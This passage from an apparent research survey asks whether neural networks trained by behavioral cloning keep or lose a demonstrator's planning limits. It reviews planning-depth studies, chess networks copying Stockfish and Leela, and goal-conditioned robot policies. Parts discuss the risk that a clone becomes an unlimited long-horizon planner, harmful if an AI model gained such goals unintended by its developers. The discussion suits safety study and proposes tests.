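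Longer episodes may also matter. Carlsmith has what he calls a hazy intuition that a model trained to care about the next month is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about the next five minutes. He considers justifying this by simplicity but doubts that "five minutes" is meaningfully simpler than "a month". Short and long horizons can take the same number of bits to specify, so only removing the horizon entirely reliably shortens the description.

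He also estimates how much capacity a simpler goal could save. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals, 50 bits are enough to specify any one of them. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. At the same rate, leaving out a 10-bit limit frees ten parameters. If networks prefer simple solutions only because they free up capacity for other uses, the pressure to drop such a limit is negligible, and even a small gain in accuracy from including it would outweigh that pressure. But if a limit never binds, including it doesn't improve accuracy, so even a negligible pressure or an accident of training could determine whether the network includes it.

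### The cost of looking further ahead

A short program can take a very long time to run. Choosing between two actions by checking every sequence of 6 steps requires examining 2⁶ = 64 sequences. For 20 steps, there are about a million. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a measure of complexity that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. By this measure, a 20-step search costs 14 bits more than a 6-step search, which exceeds the 10 bits saved by leaving out the limit. A search with no limit would never finish. (The measure doesn't rescue the search for a person's true payoffs, since the degenerate pairs run about as fast as the policy itself.)

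Removing a limit adds computation mainly when the limit is a horizon. Removing a utility cap saves computation as well as bits, because the planner no longer has to check whether each payoff exceeds the cap. Discounting is harder to classify. A planner with a γ near 1 usually has to search further to choose well, but in the simple offers above, "wait if R is above 1" is quicker to compute than "wait if Rγᵈ is above 1". A planner can also avoid deep searches by learning to estimate how good each state is in the long run. If the clone does this, computation is a much weaker obstacle to giving weight to distant payoffs.

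A neural network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute in one pass. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how far ahead language models can plan within this limit. They gave models a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, with several equally long branches leading out from its center. The model had to name the first step from the center toward a target at the end of one branch, without writing out any reasoning. The branches look alike near the center, so the model had to trace the path between the center and the target.

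Xu and colleagues report that a small transformer trained from scratch learned to plan at most 3 steps ahead. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached 5 steps after further training on the task, and GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, reached 7 when given examples in its prompt. When a model could write out its steps, it solved 20-step problems after 20 training updates. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work by Saparov and colleagues, in which small transformers learned to plan at least 15 steps ahead in a single pass because their training problems ranged from easy to hard.

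These results suggest that a clone that acts in a single pass is unlikely to learn an unlimited search. But the limit on the network's search does not depend on the demonstrator's horizon. A clone that can look 7 steps ahead could still plan further than a demonstrator that looks only 3 steps ahead, and a clone that writes out its reasoning could look much further.

One of the findings is a mild version of what Krueger describes. Models trained on problems with at most 5 steps learned a procedure they could repeat, and it also worked on problems with up to 8 steps, though less reliably. Models trained directly on problems with 6, 7 or 8 steps never did better than guessing. However, the correct answer at the greater depths was always to keep going, so this doesn't show what a network does when its demonstrator stops.

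### What networks learn first

Marty and colleagues tested whether real networks trade simplicity against accuracy as their formula predicts. The networks classified handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. A digit's shape determined the answer, apart from some noise, and its color was an easier but less reliable clue. In other versions of the task, a watermark predicted the answer better than the shape did, but to use it, a network had to memorize many arbitrary patterns.

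The researchers calculated how much training data would justify switching from the simpler clue to the more complex one, then trained networks on datasets of different sizes. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although the networks switched gradually, not suddenly as their formula predicts.

This supports the view that networks adopt a more complex explanation when enough data justifies it, which suggests that cloning could recover binding limits. But these networks were classifying images rather than imitating a planner. The study also measures a feature's complexity by how much data a network needs to learn it, which can differ greatly from the length of a program. A limit that takes 10 bits to write in a programming language could be much harder or easier for a network to learn than its length suggests. Networks may also learn short look-ahead more quickly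 than long look-ahead, in which case a short horizon would count as simple.

Theoretical work gives some support to the link between networks and short programs. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that minimizing the size of a network's weights, which developers often do to some extent, amounts to a strong preference for short programs. The paper also notes that a program's length depends on the programming language. In a language whose built-in planner looks six steps ahead, removing that limit would take extra code.

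Earlier training may have a similar effect. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network has learned structure that makes some complex solutions easier to learn. If so, human-like planning might be simpler than unlimited planning for a model pretrained on human writing, which would weaken Krueger's argument for clones built from language models.

The experiment with digits compares networks trained on different amounts of data, but Krueger's intermediate stage would occur within a single training run. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a 2019 finding that networks learn increasingly complex functions as training proceeds, starting with a linear one. It also reports that telling whether an odd or even number of certain inputs are switched on is hard for networks to learn. The main obstacle is that knowing only some of these inputs gives no information about the answer, so a network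 can't build up the solution in stages.

An intermediate stage is thus more plausible if it predicts better than the stage before it. Suppose a simple heuristic predicts 80 percent of the demonstrator's choices, and an unlimited planner predicts all of them except those that the limit changes. The unlimited planner is an improvement only if the limit changes fewer than 20 percent of choices. If the limit changes half of them, a network is unlikely to go through a stage of unlimited planning. Krueger's intermediate stage is therefore most likely when the limit rarely changes a choice, which is also when the network needs the most data to learn the limit.

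Noise could prolong such a stage. *Sometimes less is more* also describes 2026 research in which transformers were so biased toward simple functions that researchers could construct noisy datasets the transformers failed to learn from. A network might likewise treat a demonstrator's rare refusals as noise, although those experiments used simple logical functions rather than records of planning.

In Xu and colleagues' planning task, models first learned to name any neighbor of the central point, which is no better than guessing the branch. They then either discovered how to trace the whole path or got no further. This fits Krueger's suggestion that planning can arrive as a sudden insight. But the local rule came before the longer plan, so a clone might look too few steps ahead before it learns to look as far as its demonstrator. None of these studies trained a network on a demonstrator with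 a planning limit, so they can't show whether a clone learns to plan before it learns the demonstrator's limits.

Even if the stage exists, an unlimited planner in the middle of training may have no chance to do harm, because nothing carries out the model's predicted actions during behavioral cloning. The danger would come if developers stopped training at that point and put the model to use. Researchers could test for the stage directly by saving copies of a clone throughout training and giving each one choices that the demonstrator's limit affects, such as whether to take 100 units after 20 steps.

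## Experiments that estimate a known or measured planning depth

Several research groups have estimated how far ahead a demonstrator plans by fitting planners to its recorded choices. When the demonstrator is a program with a known depth, they can check the estimate. Most of these methods start from a planner that already has a setting for depth, search effort or discounting, which an ordinary clone lacks. The experiments can therefore show that choices contain information about planning depth, but not that a clone would learn it.

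### Routes in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) introduces receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP). The method learns from drivers' past trips how much they dislike each stretch of road, so that Google Maps can suggest routes people would choose themselves. It takes the road network and each trip's destination as known. Every payoff is zero or negative, and there is no discounting.

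RHIP joins two planners. The cheaper one uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find shortest paths, to compute the best route to the destination from every point. Let v₀(s) be the total payoff of that route from point s. RHIP then updates these values H times:

Qₕ(s, a) = r(s, a) + vₕ₋₁(s′),  vₕ(s) = log Σₐ e^(Qₕ(s, a)),

where r is the payoff and s′ is the point that turn a leads to. For the next H steps, the modeled driver takes each turn with probability proportional to e^Q, using the final values of Q. After that, the driver follows the best route. RHIP adjusts the payoffs until the modeled trips use the same roads as the recorded ones.

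Suppose turning left leads to a single route that costs 10, while turning right leads to another junction with two routes that each cost 10.5 in total. With H = 0, the driver always turns left. With H = 1, the driver compares 10 with 10.5 and turns left 62 percent of the time. With H = 2, having two routes on the right makes turning right more attractive, and the driver turns left 45 percent of the time.

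All three drivers consider the full cost of reaching the destination. H is the number of steps over which the driver considers alternatives to the best route. Costs beyond H keep their full weight, so H is not a planning horizon in the usual sense. MacGlashan and Littman's method for inferring goals, by contrast, ignores payoffs beyond its horizon.

The Google researchers trained on 110 million trips and tested on 10 million. In nine metropolitan areas, H = 10 gave the best routes and trained 70 percent faster than a standard method equivalent to H = ∞. The average drive covered about 100 road segments, so ten steps is roughly a tenth of a trip.

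The gain in accuracy was small. With the most flexible model of payoffs, RHIP exactly matched 50.30 percent of test drives, compared with 50.07 percent for H = ∞, 49.88 percent for H = 1 and 46.82 percent for a method equivalent to H = 0. The difference between RHIP and H = ∞ has a p-value of 0.051. The paper's headline gain of 15.9 percent more matched drives worldwide is relative to a hand-tuned formula, so it isn't evidence about H.

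The researchers suggest that drivers may consider many routes nearby and approximate farther away. But the result is weak evidence that drivers consider alternatives ten segments ahead. The test scored only the single best route under the learned payoffs, so H could affect the score only through training, and training with H = ∞ was prone to sudden large errors that a finite H avoids.

### Demonstrators with a known H

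*RHIP recovers the demonstrator's planning horizon*, a simulation in the documentation for the econirl software package, applies RHIP to demonstrators with a known planning horizon, H. Simulated travelers move through a random network of 25 points. Their payoffs depend on the length of each connection, the appeal of the next point and its distance from a goal. Each demonstrator uses RHIP's own planner with H set to 1, 2 or 3. The simulation creates 10 datasets for each value of H, each with 300 travelers taking 40 steps.

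It then fits RHIP with six values of H. The table gives the error in each resulting policy, measured by total variation, the largest difference in the probability that two policies assign to any set of actions.

| Fitted H | True H = 1 | True H = 2 | True H = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.036 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
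| 5 | 0.047 | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| ∞ | 0.060 | 0.042 | 0.031 |

The correct H has the lowest error every time. The fitting procedure probably re-estimated the three payoff weights for each H, although econirl's documentation describes the payoffs as held fixed. With the true payoffs, a planner with H = ∞ differs from the H = 1 demonstrator by 0.089, but the fitted H = ∞ planner differs by only 0.060, about a third less. If the payoffs had been fixed, these two numbers would be equal and the error at the correct H would be zero.

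If so, the result is more informative than it would be with known payoffs, because the correct H still fits best when the payoffs can adjust. But the payoffs could adjust in only three ways, and the simulation also assumes the right kind of planner, the right amount of randomness and a known network. Real demonstrators are unlikely to match a model this closely.

### Search budgets in mazes and chess

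Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer how much computation an agent does before it acts. In their example, an agent chooses an orange star over a blue one when both are easy to find. In another maze, the path to the orange star is just as long but takes more searching to find, and the agent goes to the blue star. Since the rewards and path lengths haven't changed, a limit on search is a more natural explanation than a preference for the blue star. This comparison resembles the exclusion restrictions that economists use to identify γ.

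Their method treats the budget b as unknown and chooses the payoffs R and the distribution of budgets p(b) that make the recorded actions most likely. Each action contributes

log Σ_b p(b) π(a | s; R, b)

to the total. Trying every budget costs little, because a search to depth 6 has already done the work of a search to depth 5.

In the maze experiment, an agent searches b steps ahead, where b is its budget, and then estimates the value of each position it could reach. The estimate depends on the rewards at the maze's five exits and the distances to them, ignoring walls. Jacob and colleagues simulated agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps, and the method recovered these budgets almost perfectly. It predicted 44 percent of moves in new positions. A model of noisy but unlimited planning predicted 20 percent, and one with a fixed budget of 20 steps predicted 16 percent.

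Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the inferred rewards, so the method found the right search depth without fully recovering the agents' rewards. It was given the maze, the search procedure and the formula for estimating positions, which is far more information than the recordings alone provide.

They also studied human chess games from the website Lichess, where the payoff is winning. They trained a small network to imitate about 6 million moves, and it correctly predicted 42.06 percent of moves in a test set. Adding a fixed amount of tree search, guided by the network, raised accuracy to 43.64 percent. Letting the search budget vary with the player's rating raised it to 44.17 percent. The estimated budgets were larger for stronger players, stronger opponents and slower games.

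The chess budgets have no true values to check against, but these patterns make sense. The improvement of about two percentage points suggests that the imitation network had not learned everything about the players' moves that search could explain. A larger network might have learned more.

### How far ahead people plan

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, measured planning in a game where two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. Their model scores positions by counting features such as three pieces in a row, then builds a tree of possible moves, extending the most promising line first. It discards moves that look poor, adds noise and sometimes leaves out a feature. They define planning depth as the length of the best line in the finished tree, counting both players' moves.

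The model, fitted separately to each of 40 people, predicted 40.8 percent of the moves left out of the fitting. The estimated depths were mostly between 4 and 6 moves. In another experiment, 30 people played five sessions each, and their estimated depth increased by about 0.26 moves per session. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, estimated depth increased by about 0.9 moves from the first 20 to the last 20 of 100 games.

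To check their measure of planning depth, van Opheusden and colleagues gave players 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Estimated depth rose by about 0.04 moves for each extra second, as expected if the measure reflects how much people compute. The model also predicted some of the variation in response times, and the squares it searched tended to be those that players looked at.

The estimates of 4 to 6 moves are less certain than the increases in depth. They exceed the depths that players described and that earlier studies found. The model stops searching at a random point, so it often continues after its decision is settled, while people stop more sensibly. When the researchers added a rule for stopping early, the estimated depths fell. The players' choices alone could not determine the threshold for that rule, but experts planned further ahead than novices across a range of thresholds.

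Practice also affects planning depth, so one person's recordings may mix several depths. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* uses the four-in-a-row estimates, which correspond to a search about five moves deep, only to model an expert. It compares that model with a simpler one for people new to a game.

### The best-fitting discount factor can be wrong

In the econirl simulation, the setting that best reproduced the demonstrator's behavior was the true one. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) found in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the best-fitting setting often differs from the true one when the analyst has limited data and must also infer the payoffs. Their simulated experts had γ = 0.99 and moved around grids of 100 or 225 squares. The analyst knew how actions change the state.

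For each of 20 randomly chosen discount factors below 0.99, they inferred payoffs from 80 percent of the recordings and tested the resulting planner on the rest. They kept the factor that led to the fewest wrong actions. In all four tasks, this factor gave a more accurate copy of the expert than 0.99 did. A second algorithm, which uses a planning horizon, also did best with a horizon shorter than the true 20 steps.

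The expert's own γ was 0.99 throughout, but the best γ also changed with the amount of data. It was high with very few recordings, fell as more were added, then rose again. A γ chosen for how well it predicts can therefore be useful for imitating someone even if it is a poor measure of their patience.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. They derive an upper bound on the planner's loss that is the sum of two terms. The first comes from inferring payoffs from limited data and contains the factor 1/(1−γ)², which is a hundred times larger at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.9. The second comes from planning with too low a γ and shrinks to zero as γ approaches the true value. The sum can therefore be lowest at an intermediate γ.

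They also argue that a larger γ makes more policies possible, but this is doubtful. If the analyst can choose the payoffs freely, any policy can be optimal for any γ. The experimental result may instead depend on which of the many possible payoffs each algorithm selects.

### Learning the planner from examples

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn a demonstrator's planning method without specifying its limits. They trained a neural network to predict the demonstrator's actions from a map and its payoffs. This is close to behavioral cloning, except that the network is given the payoffs and has ten rounds of planning built into its structure.

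The demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some were myopic and planned only a short distance ahead. Others discounted hyperbolically, and these either failed to foresee that their preferences would change or planned around the change. Each type also had a noisy version that sometimes chose worse actions.

The researchers used 8,000 demonstrations. In one version of the method, the network learned to plan from 7,000 tasks with known payoffs, and the researchers then used it to infer the payoffs in the other 1,000. In another version, no payoffs were known, but the network started out as a copy of an optimal planner. For comparison, the researchers also inferred payoffs with networks trained to copy simulated optimal or noisily optimal demonstrators. They scored the inferred payoffs by giving them to an optimal planner and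 measuring what share of the maximum true reward it collected.

| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed noisily optimal | Learned, 7,000 payoffs known | Learned, no payoffs known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 83% | 77% | 81% | 83% |
| Myopic, noisy | 78% | 91% | 96% | 92% |
| Hyperbolic, doesn't foresee change, noisy | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% |
| Hyperbolic, foresees change, noisy | 52% | 75% | 99% | 77% |

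Learning the planner helped most with the noisy hyperbolic demonstrators, provided that many payoffs were known. For the myopic demonstrator without noise, it was no better than assuming optimal planning. For an optimal demonstrator, using a network trained with known payoffs instead of an exact planning algorithm lowered the reward from 98 to 87 percent of the maximum.

The most relevant result for cloning comes from a version that started with neither known payoffs nor an optimal planner. The payoffs it inferred were nearly useless, earning an average of 2.6 percent of the maximum reward. But when Shah and colleagues moved the walls but not the payoffs, this version predicted 63 percent of the myopic demonstrator's actions, compared with 55 percent for the version trained on 7,000 known payoffs.

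This is a practical example of Armstrong and Mindermann's point that a wrong planner and wrong payoffs can together produce the right behavior. A model can predict a limited planner fairly well in new environments without distinguishing the planner's limit from its goals.

The test doesn't show whether the network kept the demonstrator's myopia, because Shah and colleagues scored predictions across whole maps and did not single out squares where a longer plan would lead to a different move. The built-in planning also limited how far ahead the network could plan, since each round passes reward information only a short distance across the map.

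### The missing test with an ordinary clone

A direct test would train an ordinary network to copy a planner of known depth, then give it choices where looking further ahead leads to a different action. None of the studies above did this, and no other published example has been found. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* comes close by training networks on data from four-in-a-row. But it uses the networks to estimate how predictable human moves are and to improve a model of human planning, and its demonstrators are people whose exact planning depth is unknown.

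*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* uses a suitable task, in which people collect gems on a grid without visiting any point twice. Some puzzles can be solved by always going to the nearest gem, but others lead to a dead end unless the player plans up to eight gems ahead.

Suppose a program that plans three gems ahead provides the demonstrations. One clone could train only on puzzles where planning eight gems ahead would lead to the same moves, so the three-gem limit never affects the demonstrations. Another could train on a mixture that also includes puzzles where the program reaches a dead end. Both would then attempt new puzzles that require planning five gems ahead. A clone that reproduces the limit should enter the same dead ends as the program, while one that plans further ahead should solve the puzzles. Comparing individual moves would also show whether a clone fails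 in ways that neither a three-gem nor an eight-gem planner would.

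## Networks trained to copy a search program

Chess programs come closest so far to providing the missing test. An engine such as Stockfish chooses a move by searching possible continuations, and the user sets how long it searches. Several groups have trained neural networks to reproduce the results of these searches in a single pass. The demonstrator's search limit is therefore known, though usually as a time or a number of positions rather than a number of moves ahead.

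### Stockfish as the demonstrator

For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position, with 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion move values, each an estimated chance of winning, for about 530 million positions. They trained transformers with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters to predict these values. To play, each network predicts the value of every legal move and picks the highest-valued one.

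In a tournament between programs, the largest network reached a rating of 2299, compared with 2711 for the version of Stockfish that produced its training data. With that gap, Stockfish would be expected to score about 91 percent of the points. The network fully solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles, and Stockfish solved 99.8 percent. Memorization can't explain the network's puzzle score, because only 1.33 percent of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data.

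These networks predict values, so they aren't clones in the strict sense. For comparison, Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks to predict only Stockfish's chosen move, which is behavioral cloning.

| What the network predicts | Puzzles solved | Picks Stockfish's move | Relative rating with equal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | 63.0% | +252 |
| Value of each position | 77.5% | 58.5% | +264 |
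| Chosen move | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 |

The two middle columns compare networks trained on the same million games, which gave the move-value network about 30 times as many data points as the others. In the last column, every network had 40 million data points, and the clone was still about 250 rating points behind. Ruoss and colleagues think this is because the best move alone is less informative than a value, since it leaves out how much better that move was than the other moves.

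Networks trained on 50-millisecond Stockfish evaluations solved 84.0 percent of puzzles, and those trained on 500-millisecond evaluations solved 83.3 percent. These similar scores are weak evidence that a demonstrator's search limit makes no difference to the network, because Stockfish already solves 99.8 percent of the puzzles with 50 milliseconds per move, so more time could change the result on very few of them. A better test would use positions where the two time limits lead Stockfish to different moves, and check which move each network ranks higher.

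### Winning positions that all score 100 percent

Ruoss and colleagues noticed that their network sometimes failed to finish games it was winning, because of how they had prepared the data. Stockfish usually scores a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, which they converted to a chance of winning:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns)).

When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports how many moves the mate will take. Ruoss and colleagues set the value of every such position to 100 percent, so a mate in 3 has the same value as a mate in 20. They also sorted the values into 128 bins, and any advantage of more than about 13 pawns falls into the top bin.

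In one game, the network could have forced mate in 3 moves but played a move that forced mate in 5. A single delay like this is harmless, but the network has no record of its earlier moves, so it may switch to a different winning plan on every turn. Each extra move is another chance for a mistake. If each carried a 1 percent risk of throwing away the win, 50 extra moves would lose it 39 percent of the time. The network did sometimes draw or even lose such games.

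Utility here is capped but not discounted, so a mate in 3 and a mate in 5 are worth the same. Any discount factor below 1 would break the tie. With γ = 0.99 per move, the mate in 3 would be worth 0.970 and the mate in 5 would be worth 0.951. Without discounting, postponing a certain win doesn't lower its value. The agent in the earlier stopping problem never stops because waiting always looks better, but an agent can also lose a win when waiting looks just as good as winning now.

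The cap came from the conversion to percentages, since Stockfish distinguishes a mate in 3 from a mate in 5. It also affected the behavioral cloning data. Ruoss and colleagues recorded the move with the highest percentage as Stockfish's choice and broke ties arbitrarily, so when several moves forced mate, the recorded move did not depend on how quickly it led to mate. A clone that always played the quickest mate would therefore have gotten some of these examples wrong.

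The network kept the cap, contrary to what Krueger's argument might suggest. But this was an easy case, because the network learned directly from capped values and didn't have to infer the cap from choices.

Ruoss and colleagues worked around the problem with a rule outside the network. If the five best moves all have predicted values above 99 percent and Stockfish's evaluation confirms this, the program plays whichever of them Stockfish rates highest.

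### Networks that copy their own search

AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows the same principles, generate their own demonstrations. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes the process for Leela. The network has a policy output, which gives each move a probability, and a value output, which predicts the result of the game. As the engine plays against itself, Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs to decide which continuations to examine. The search visits a move more often if the policy favors it or it leads to positions with good predicted results. The engine then plays the most visited move.

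Training adjusts the policy to match the share of visits that each move received. If 700 of the search's 1,000 visits went to one move, the target probability for that move is 0.7. The policy therefore clones a planner that looks further ahead than a single pass of the network can. As the policy improves, it guides the search better, and the search produces better demonstrations.

The clone is still much weaker than the search. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, Leela's policy was rated 2292 on its own and 2858 with 400 simulations per move. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a larger gap for another engine of this type, from 1658 without search to 3251 with 100,000 searches per move.

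*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) gives two reasons why training a network to copy a search prepares it poorly to play without one. Visit counts are only a rough guide to which move is best for a player that won't search afterward. The training games also come from a player that searches, so the network reaches different positions when it plays on its own, as happens when other clones' errors compound.

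A Leela network was trained further by playing against itself without search, with a penalty for dropping moves that the original policy rated as promising. After about 2,000 updates, it solved 81 percent of mate-in-four puzzles, up from 77 percent, and played at least as well as before. A network trained without the penalty became more likely to find short mates but much less likely to find long ones. Its typical probability of producing a full mate-in-five solution fell to 7 percent of the original value. Training a clone further on game results can therefore weaken its long plans, even when winning is the only goal.

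### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

A policy network could reproduce a search program's moves by recognizing patterns, without considering any future moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the internals of a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Its developers had trained it with supervised learning on the search results of an earlier model, so it is a behavioral clone. The researchers used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the first player's second turn.

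The network keeps separate internal activations for each square of the board. In the first test, the researchers replaced one square's activations with those from a slightly altered position. When they did this to the square where the third move would land, the log-odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The most influential square in each puzzle, excluding these three squares (the third move's landing square, the first move's landing square and the square changed in the altered position), had an average effect of 0.55.

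They also found an attention head, a component that passes information between squares, that often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting a single number in this head to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the third move's landing square from the activations. It was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a classifier trained the same way on a network with random weights.

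In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied similar tests to longer solutions. The network used information about the fifth move and showed weak signs of using information about the seventh, which is the player's fourth turn. In positions with two good first moves, disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network favor the other, which suggests that it compares alternatives. Cruz acknowledges that these tests can't determine whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching. Monte Carlo tree search has no fixed depth, so the apparent limit of seven moves probably comes from the network rather than its demonstrator.

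A network can also find the correct move in an earlier layer and then play a different one. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move the same network would choose after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer favored the correct move but the final output did not. The tests from Jenner and colleagues showed look-ahead in these puzzles too. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers shifted the network toward safer moves. When the researchers altered the activations to make the network respond less to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles.

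The demonstrator would not have made the same mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on these positions, it gave the correct move 93.1 percent of its visits on average. They think such positions probably never came up in training, so the network applied a preference for safety that usually works. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in a newer Leela network. That network gave an immediate checkmate a probability of 28.8 percent and a more cautious move 35.8 percent, apparently because it gave too much weight to defense.

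These cases complicate any attempt to estimate a clone's planning depth from its moves. An observer who saw the network miss a mate in two would probably conclude that it couldn't look that far ahead, even though it had found the mate and chosen another move. Further training can lead the network to play such moves. Miłosz and colleagues found that the correct move was their original network's second choice in 71 percent of the puzzles it failed, and their extra training mostly fixed near misses of this kind.

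### Clones that outplay their demonstrators

Clones of human chess players can be stronger than the people they copy. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in Lichess games, using only games by players rated up to a chosen level. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 each reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 was not stronger than the players it copied.

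The improvement depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks moves other than its most probable one. If every demonstrator is equally likely to have labeled each situation, a perfect clone at the normal temperature performs as well as the average demonstrator. At a temperature near zero, the clone almost always plays its most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote among the demonstrators. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 percent. The estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

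A vote like this can look like deeper planning. Suppose 40 percent of players see a winning combination three turns deep, and the rest are spread evenly over six other moves. The clone then plays the combination every time, although most of its demonstrators would miss it. But if the other 60 percent all make the same tempting capture, the clone always makes that capture. Averaging therefore removes only the errors that vary between players, and it reinforces errors that most of them share. If every demonstrator stops looking after three turns and this leads most of them to the same mistake, a low temperature makes the clone repeat it more consistently.

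Zhang and colleagues attribute their result to removing errors and say it isn't evidence of new abstract reasoning. They measured playing strength, not planning depth, so they can't rule out that their models also planned further ahead. But their explanation doesn't require deeper planning, and it fits the failure of the model trained on players rated up to 1500, whose moves were less varied.

### Unfamiliar positions and longer paths

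A clone that had learned to search in general should handle positions unlike those in its training data. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tested this with a 270-million-parameter transformer trained to predict Stockfish's chosen move. The researchers removed from the training data all positions that can arise only after a pawn becomes another piece, such as boards with three white queens.

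| Test positions | Legal moves | Picks Stockfish's move |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with removed types of position | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| More pieces of one type than usual | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The clone had learned how the pieces move well enough to apply the rules in very unfamiliar positions. It still chose moves well in puzzles but did much worse elsewhere. The last column probably exaggerates the decline, because a player with 15 knights may have many winning moves, and choosing a different one from Stockfish isn't a mistake.

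Full games avoid this problem. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the clone came third out of six in standard chess but fifth in Chess960, where the back-row pieces start in a random order. Ruoss and colleagues saw a similar drop when their smallest network played other programs, with its rating falling from 2054 in standard chess to 1539 in Chess960. On Lichess, where the clone's opponents included people, its rating was about the same in both games. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people, like the clone, rely on familiar openings, while Stockfish searches the same way wherever the pieces start.

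The clone finished last in Horde, a variant where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. It still won 76 of its 250 games as Black, so it adapted somewhat to a goal it had never seen. These results suggest that the clone partly relies on familiar positions, but they don't rule out look-ahead, because a program that searches can also play badly if it misjudges the positions at the end of its search.

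Path-finding tasks measure look-ahead more directly, because the researcher knows how many steps each problem requires. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. A model trained on an even mix of problems requiring up to 12 steps of look-ahead solved them almost perfectly. It also solved problems requiring 13 or 14 steps, but nothing longer. Another model, trained on randomly generated problems without balancing their difficulty, had low accuracy even at 5 steps, although its training data included such problems.

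The answers in such tasks are correct however long the path is, so the clone's 12-step limit came from the training data and not from a limit in the demonstrator. Krueger's example shows the opposite error, in which the clone loses a limit. The models that Xu and colleagues trained on problems of up to 5 steps also reached only slightly further, to about 8 steps.

The number of layers can also limit how far ahead a network searches. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) studies transformers trained on written records of a depth-first search, which follows one path until it gets stuck and then backs up. It proves that, beyond a minimum number of layers, each additional layer can double how far the network checks ahead before every move. This result describes what a network can do with suitable weights, and the paper notes that large trained models seem to search more approximately.

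## Cloned policies sent to goals farther away than any demonstrated

Transformers that learned path-finding from examples could handle paths only slightly longer than those examples. Robotics researchers have studied a similar limit in cloned policies that steer a robot to a place the user chooses.

### Goal-conditioned cloning

In goal-conditioned cloning, the clone receives a goal state g as well as the current state s, so its policy has the form π(a|s, g). The training program picks a state in a recording, treats some later state in the same recording as the goal, and trains the clone to predict the action the demonstrator took in the earlier state. This way, nobody has to label the recordings with the demonstrator's aims.

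Suppose a corridor has cells numbered 1 to 9. Some recordings run from cell 1 to cell 5, and others from cell 5 to cell 9. The clone learns to step right from cell 1 when the goal is any cell from 2 to 5. The recordings include cell 1 as a start and cell 9 as a goal, but never both in the same recording, so the training loss doesn't determine what the clone does when a user sends it from cell 1 to cell 9.

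If a cloned policy reaches a goal farther away than any demonstrated, it has joined pieces of separate demonstrations, which researchers call stitching. It has also shown horizon generalization, the term Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) use in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* for reaching distant goals after training only on near ones.

Stitching can fail even when the new trip is no longer than the old ones. In *GTI*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) recorded a scripted controller crossing a square through a narrow gap in the middle, always from the top left to the bottom right or from the top right to the bottom left. A plain goal-conditioned clone made both trips but never got from the top left to the bottom left.

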